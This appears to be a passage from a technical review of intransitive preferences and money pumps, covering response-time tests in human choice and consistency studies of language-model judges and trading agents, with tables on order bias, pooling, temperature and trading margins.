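Researchers have long disputed whether people have stable cycles. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and found that only one of his participants violated transitivity to a statistically significant degree. Choice frequencies alone can't settle the dispute, because lopsided errors could lead someone to choose the worse option most of the time.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore also used the time people took to choose. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. If errors average zero but make the worse option win more often, the rarer choices of the better option must come from strong apparent preferences, so they should be fast. If x wins more often and the choices of y are not unusually fast, such errors cannot explain why x wins.

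In their test, the data reveal a preference for x over y if x leads among the choices made within every time limit. Suppose someone chooses x 12 times and y 8 times. If x leads 5 to 2 within one second, 9 to 5 within two seconds, and is also ahead at every other limit, the person prefers x. If the three fastest choices were all for y, the test is inconclusive.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments with gambles. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people made 960 choices each. The test was conclusive for every pair in 21% of the possible cycles, and 19% of those were truly circular. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people made 200 choices each, and the corresponding figures were 54% and 14%.

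These percentages are shares of all possible cycles, not of the circles that people's choices formed. Going by majority choices alone, about 21% of possible cycles were circular in the first experiment and 15% in the second. The response times confirmed 19% of these circles as real in the first experiment and 40% in the second, and left the others undecided. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, switching between orderly rankings could not explain the confirmed circles either.

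Many of the most common circles resembled the one from P to T and back. In Kalenscher's experiment, some people gave up 3 percentage points of winning chance for $25 more, three times in a row, and then gave up the whole $75 to get the 9 points back. The opposite pattern, with small steps towards a better chance and one large step back, also occurred.

The method depends on response time reflecting strength of preference in the same way for every pair. If people use a quick rule for some pairs and think carefully about others, a fast choice may not mean a strong preference. With that reservation, the method gives better evidence of real circles in human choice than frequencies alone. When a language model answers in one token, a designer can read the strength of preference directly from the logits.

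### How well one ranking fits language models

Other studies have found that a single ranking describes language models' choices fairly well. Buchanan and Foster's models, for example, chose between portfolios nearly transitively. However, language models that judge other models' answers sometimes show cycles in their preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas. Three areas involved saving lives (of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species), and the fourth was political policies. For each model and area, they fitted a single set of values with Thurstone's normal model and used it to predict choices on held-out pairs. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, ranging from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 fits.

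This is compatible with the results of Chawla and colleagues, because Zhou and Ackerman counted only whether the fitted values predicted the right choice. Strong stochastic transitivity also concerns how often a model makes each choice. Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the variation between repeated answers, and many of their pairs were easy, such as saving 1,000 people or one. They did not test whether a mixture of rankings would have predicted better.

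An accuracy of 94.4% does not rule out stable cycles either. If the remaining 5.6% of choices were real departures from the ranking, spread evenly and independently over all pairs, about 1 in 20 sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. The true share is probably lower, because departures are more likely between outcomes of similar value, and some of the 5.6% may come from errors in the fitted values.

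Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found weaker support for a single ranking. They gave five models short descriptions of two moral violations, each breaking one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which was worse. They used six sets of descriptions at different levels of severity and presented each set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. The models didn't reason first, and Wasson and colleagues read the first-token probabilities directly, so there was no sampling noise.

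In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely choices formed a consistent ranking. Chance would produce far fewer, since 21 coin flips give a consistent ranking of seven items about once in 416 attempts. But the model chose the higher-ranked violation with at least 90% probability in every pair in only 8 of those 36 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities. Any such mixture must satisfy

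p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

The person who chooses correctly 95%, 95% and 75% of the time has a single ranking but fails this test, because the sum is 1.15. Only 13 of the 60 sets could have come from a mixture. Switching therefore explains these models' choices poorly, and errors that vary from pair to pair seem a more likely cause of much of the inconsistency.

Presentation order was one source of such errors. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all six severity levels and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For three of these four, including GPT-5.2, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

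Averaging over both orders is still a good rule for a trading agent, as long as the agent does it for every offer. If the designer averages during testing but the deployed agent sees each offer in only one order, the test can show a consistent ranking that the agent does not follow when it trades.

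## What have trials of language-model judges and traders shown?

Developers often use language models as judges that pick the better of two answers, and then check whether the verdicts are consistent with one another. These checks also test noisy trading, because a dealer could exploit a trader whose preferences were as circular as the judge's verdicts.

In a typical comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, writes a short explanation, and names the better answer or declares a tie. Because many judges favour the answer in one position, the developer asks again with the answers swapped and records a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This procedure gives some protection, even without a margin, to a trader that refuses to trade when the result is a tie.

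### Counting circles

If the judge must name a winner in every pair, the number of wins is enough to count the circles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith. With n items, of which item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of circular triples is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples. The second counts the triples that aren't circular, since in each of those exactly one item beats both others. For example, if four items win 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, there are four triples and the first item beats both others in three of them, so one triple is circular.

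Ties make the count harder to interpret. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds of violation. In one, x beats y and y beats z, but x doesn't beat z. In the other, x ties with y and y ties with z, but x and z don't tie.

A trading margin can produce the second pattern even when nothing is wrong, because two differences can each fall below the margin while their sum reaches it, as with Luce's cups of coffee. This pattern poses no risk to a trader who refuses to trade between tied options. The first pattern is a fault, because with a fixed margin and no noise, the gap between x and z would be at least twice the margin.

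### TrustJudge's pooled verdicts

Wang and colleagues collected answers to questions from two standard tests and looked for violations in sets of four or five answers. They replaced the usual rule for conflicting verdicts with one that adds the judge's probabilities from both orders of the answers.

Suppose that when x is shown first, the judge gives x a 50% chance of being better, y 30% and a tie 20%. When y is shown first, it gives y 45%, x 40% and a tie 15%. The most likely verdicts conflict, so the usual rule records a tie. Under the new rule, the totals are 0.90 for x, 0.75 for y and 0.35 for a tie, so x wins.

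This table gives the share of sets with at least one violation, and how often the judge's verdict exactly matched the reference verdict:

| Judge | Sets of four, usual → pooled | Sets of five, usual → pooled | Exact matches, usual → pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
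| GPT-4o | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

A set of five contains ten triples, so the rate per triple is much lower than these figures. Wang and colleagues tested one model trained to reason, a version of Llama 3.1 (8B). It had violations in 44.6% of sets of four under the usual rule, more than twice the rate of the ordinary version.

The improvement shouldn't be credited to a margin. TrustJudge can also declare a tie when the two leading totals are within a set tolerance of each other, but the default tolerance is zero. Wang and colleagues trace most violations to ties, and pooling works largely by settling them, whereas a margin creates more ties.

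The gap in the example above is 0.15, so a tolerance of 0.2 would restore the tie. For a judge that has no order bias and gives ties negligible probability, that tolerance means declaring a tie unless one answer has a probability above 55%, which is a margin of only 0.2 logits at a temperature of 1. A margin of 4.6 logits would require a tolerance of 1.96 out of a possible 2. The tolerance can be smaller than that because reading the probabilities removes the randomness of the final token, leaving only the noise from the explanation.

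Wang and colleagues tried a range of tolerances and recommend a small positive one. A wider tolerance produces more ties, and their accuracy score counts a tie as a wrong verdict when one answer is better. Widening the tolerance can therefore only lower the score on those pairs. A trading agent can combine its judgments from both orders of presentation and then apply its margin to the result.

### Close pairs

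Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show that judges are inconsistent mainly when two texts are close in quality. Six models compared 200 school reading passages by how easy they were to understand, and each model saw every pair in both orders. Teachers had already rated the passages, so Brocai and Becker could sort the pairs by the size of the real difference. The first two columns of figures show how often a model chose the same passage in both orders:

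| Judge | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Triples with two ties and a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 9.5% |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 70% | 92% | 6.2% |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 73% | 97% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 9% | 46% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 57% | 96% | 7.8% |

For every model, 0.0% of triples were strict circles, in which each of three passages beats one of the others. The same was true when the models compared 200 student essays. Nearly all the violations were chains of ties that a trader could safely ignore.

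Asking in both orders thus works much like a margin. A trader built on GPT-5.4-mini that swapped only when both verdicts agreed would refuse 34% of the closest pairs and 4% of those furthest apart. Designers want this pattern, but two matching verdicts can still both be wrong.

The direction of the order bias was less predictable. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts conflicted, it favoured the first text 97% of the time with the passages but only 3% of the time with the essays. Correcting for the bias by a fixed number of logits, measured on one task, could therefore make it worse on another.

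Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, because in the Bradley–Terry model reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the gap between the two items' scores. Their results support this. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. Errors on close pairs do more harm to a trader than to a judge, because the trader pays a fee each time it switches between near-equals.

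A finding by Pokharel and colleagues appears to contradict the close-pair explanation. When three small language models compared households in need of housing, or emergency patients, the share of circular triples stayed about constant as the number of items grew. In the theoretical model that Pokharel and colleagues analyse, the share falls towards zero. Items in that model are evenly spaced and circles come almost entirely from neighbours, but as the number of items grows, most triples contain only distant items.

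The constant share of circular triples is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pokharel and colleagues varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from one collection of verdicts. A random subset has on average the same share of circular triples as the whole collection, whatever caused them.

A model can produce similar rankings from run to run and still be open to a money pump. In the study's comparison of three models, Qwen 2.5 (7B) had the most similar rankings from run to run on all four data sets but was the least transitive on three of them. Because the sampling temperature was only 0.1, many of its circles were probably stable or came from the random order of presentation.

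### Did the agent change its mind, or did the market change?

Judges don't hold anything, so they can't buy an item and sell it again. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, report that language models do this when they trade, sometimes selling immediately after buying. They offer four explanations:

1. The model judges each situation afresh and has no lasting sense of what it holds.
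2. Prices move continuously but the model must answer "buy", "hold" or "sell", so a tiny change can tip the answer. Professional traders use tolerance bands to prevent this.
3. The model labels the current situation with the most reasonable action, and doesn't plan for long-term profit after costs.
4. Nothing outside the model, such as a minimum holding period, stops it from acting on every change of mind.

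The second explanation describes a missing trading margin, and the fourth describes a missing mechanical limit. Zhang and colleagues also report that writing holding periods or past actions into the prompt didn't fully stop the reversals.

The experiment measured the instability by having six models trade Bitcoin once a day throughout 2025. Each model received the past 30 days of prices and some technical indicators. Each purchase invested all the model's money, each sale closed its whole position, and trades cost nothing. Each model traded the full year five times at a temperature of 0 and five times at 0.7.

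At a temperature of 0, two runs of GPT-5.2 chose the same action on 88% of days on average. Two runs of Gemini 3 Pro agreed on only 36% to 48% of days, depending on the pair. Raising the temperature to 0.7 hardly changed agreement for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 84% to 68% for DeepSeek V3.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the differences at temperature 0 come from rounding in the hardware and from the way some models route text through different parts of the network. An agent can therefore have fresh noise at every offer even at temperature 0.

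High agreement between runs is partly a result of inactivity, since GPT-5.2 held on about 80% of days. Two runs that chose entirely at random, each holding 80% of the time, buying 10% and selling 10%, would still agree on 66% of days.

These figures measure noise between runs and don't count reversals. Every run used the same prompt, which had no tolerance band, so the second explanation is still a conjecture. Some reversals may be sensible, since new prices arrive every day.

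Replaying the same day several times can separate the two causes. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to own Bitcoin, and its chance of saying yes is p today and q tomorrow. If the noise is independent, the chance that the two decisions differ is

p + q − 2pq = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is how often two replays of the same day would disagree, averaged over the two days. The last term is the increase in reversals caused by new information. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.6, the two days' decisions differ 52% of the time. Noise accounts for 48 of those percentage points and new information for 4. Each replay must show the agent the same holding, because a different holding is new information.

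Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, replayed 280 frozen situations from a live trading system, so news could not have caused any change in a model's choices. They removed the option to stay out of the market and gave each situation to the models three times at a temperature of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%.

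The changes had no measurable cost, but only because the original choices were no better than chance. Replacing one random pick with another loses only the fee. At the fleet's standard fee of 0.055% per side, closing one position and opening another costs 0.11% of the position's size. Every such switch is a false trade because no true gain offsets that fee.

### Consensus before trading

Noise can also enter through the information an agent reads. In *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026), several language models independently gather reports on a company's finances, the market, the news and public sentiment. Software splits the reports into single claims and groups those that agree in meaning and in any numbers they contain. A group scores higher the more models support it and the more alike its claims are. The trading model relies mainly on the high-scoring groups. If three models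 report revenue growth of about 8% and a fourth reports 15%, the 15% figure gets little weight.

Li and colleagues recorded the decision each agent would make after each stage of reading and compared it with the agent's final decision. Agents with the consensus filter reversed their decisions less often as they read. In tests on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024, the average return rose from about 10% to 26%. The largest fall from a peak also grew, from about 3% to 8%, so the agents took more risk.

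These reversals are hard to interpret because each stage adds information, so an agent that changes its mind after reading the accounts may be right to do so. The reversals happen before any trade, so they cost nothing, and Li and colleagues leave transaction costs for future work. Like averaging, the filter is best seen as a way to reduce noise, and shared errors limit both.

### Mechanical limits in two live fleets

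Barton and colleagues also describe six months of trading by two fleets of agents that their company built. In the first fleet, 3,505 accounts traded twelve joke cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. The agents traded in only 4% of their 7.5 million decisions, but that still came to about 300,000 transactions, or about 86 per account.

Each swap cost 2.3%. Selling a token and buying it straight back therefore cost 4.5% of its value, and doing this ten times would cost 37%. The median account finished with about half its money, though this also reflects changes in the tokens' prices.

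The second fleet made leveraged bets on price movements, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The typical position held for less than an hour lost 0.15% of the account, while the typical position held for more than a day gained 0.23%. This doesn't prove that a minimum holding period would help, because agents may have closed their bad positions sooner.

The evidence for mechanical exits is better, because Barton and colleagues compared results on the same positions. Their rule closes a position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, and the agent can't act on a change of mind between those limits. The rule improved the result by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding forced closures, in which a leveraged position loses so much that the exchange closes it. Without those cases, the improvement was 0.17 points. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made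 the fleet profitable.

Like a margin, this kind of rule uses ordinary code to compare a number with a fixed limit. But it depends on price movements since the purchase, not on how good the alternatives are, so it is only indirect evidence for a margin.

Written instructions were less reliable. In the second fleet, the owner's strategy text often overrode the setting for how frequently to trade. Agents in the first fleet followed the setting more closely. On the lowest activity setting, they traded in 1.5% of decisions, and in 4% when the owner's text insisted on trading. Making agents state how far the price was from a forced closure didn't make them more careful either. Those that stated it had forced closures in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the others, probably because aggressive agents were more likely to state it.

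All this favours putting a margin in code, where the model can't ignore it. Code can fail too. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exits.

Zhang and colleagues go further and have the model write the whole trading strategy as a program, which then makes every decision. The program always gives the same answer for the same data, so the model's noise enters only once, when it writes the code. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 0.7 made almost no difference to average results. But a program that buys above a certain price and sells below it will still trade back and forth when the price hovers around that level, unless it includes a tolerance band.

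### Selling for less than the buying price

Kahneman's mug owners asked about twice as much for a mug as other students would pay. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in language models. The researchers asked models about everyday objects, such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella. In one version of the question, the model had just received the object and gave the lowest price it would accept for it. In the other, the model didn't own the object and gave the highest price it would pay.

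The study is mainly about the effects of emotional prompts, but the reversal appeared in the neutral condition. There, each of the four models tested (Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 7B) would on average sell for less than it would pay. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to offer fair prices instead of looking after their own interests.

A trading margin of m puts the selling price 2m above the buying price, so the margin is negative when the selling price is lower than the buying price. Suppose an agent will pay up to 9 for a mug and sell it for as little as 7. It behaves as if the mug were worth 8 and its margin were −1. A dealer can sell the agent the mug for 9, buy it back for 7, and repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

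The dealer doesn't need to wait for an error. Tak and colleagues always took the most likely token, so there was no sampling noise, and lowering the temperature wouldn't help. To stop the trading, the designer has to widen the margin by at least half the gap (1 in this case), plus the usual allowance for noise.

A designer could easily miss this problem by testing only choices between a sure payment and a gamble. When Qwen3 (4B) reasoned before making such choices, it switched abruptly from one option to the other at the point where their average payouts were equal. From that result, a designer would conclude that the model has almost no noise and needs almost no margin. The test offers therefore need to include purchases and sales.

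Code that compares stated values can make the error larger. If it asks for a selling price for the held item and a buying price for the offered one, it values a held mug at 7 and an identical offered mug at 9, and the agent swaps every time for an apparent gain of 2. Asking the same neutral question about both items, such as what each would sell for in a shop, avoids this.

A model's stated prices may not match what it does when it can trade, and a model given both questions in one conversation might detect the contradiction. The tested models are also open-weight and mostly small, so the results don't establish whether the strongest current models have the same gap.

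### Varying the margin and the temperature together

None of these trials varied both the margin and the temperature while counting both circles and missed gains. Wang and colleagues varied the tolerance but kept the temperature at 1, and Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature without a margin.

For a model that answers in one token, the logistic formula predicts what such an experiment should find. In this table, a dealer offers three equally good items in a circle, once each, and a separate seller offers an item that is better by 4 logits:

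| Temperature | Full circles, no margin | Good item refused, no margin | Full circles, margin of 2 logits | Good item refused, margin of 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.03% | 0.0006% | 1.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.5% | 1.8% | 0.17% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 12.5% | 12% | 1.9% | 27% |

Without a margin, temperature should not affect how often an agent trades in circles among equal items, because each choice is a coin flip at any temperature above zero. With a margin, lowering the temperature should reduce both circles and missed gains. If temperature had little effect even with a margin, most of the agent's inconsistency would have to come from something other than the sampling of its answer. GPT-5.2's agreement was nearly identical at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, which suggests that this is a real possibility.
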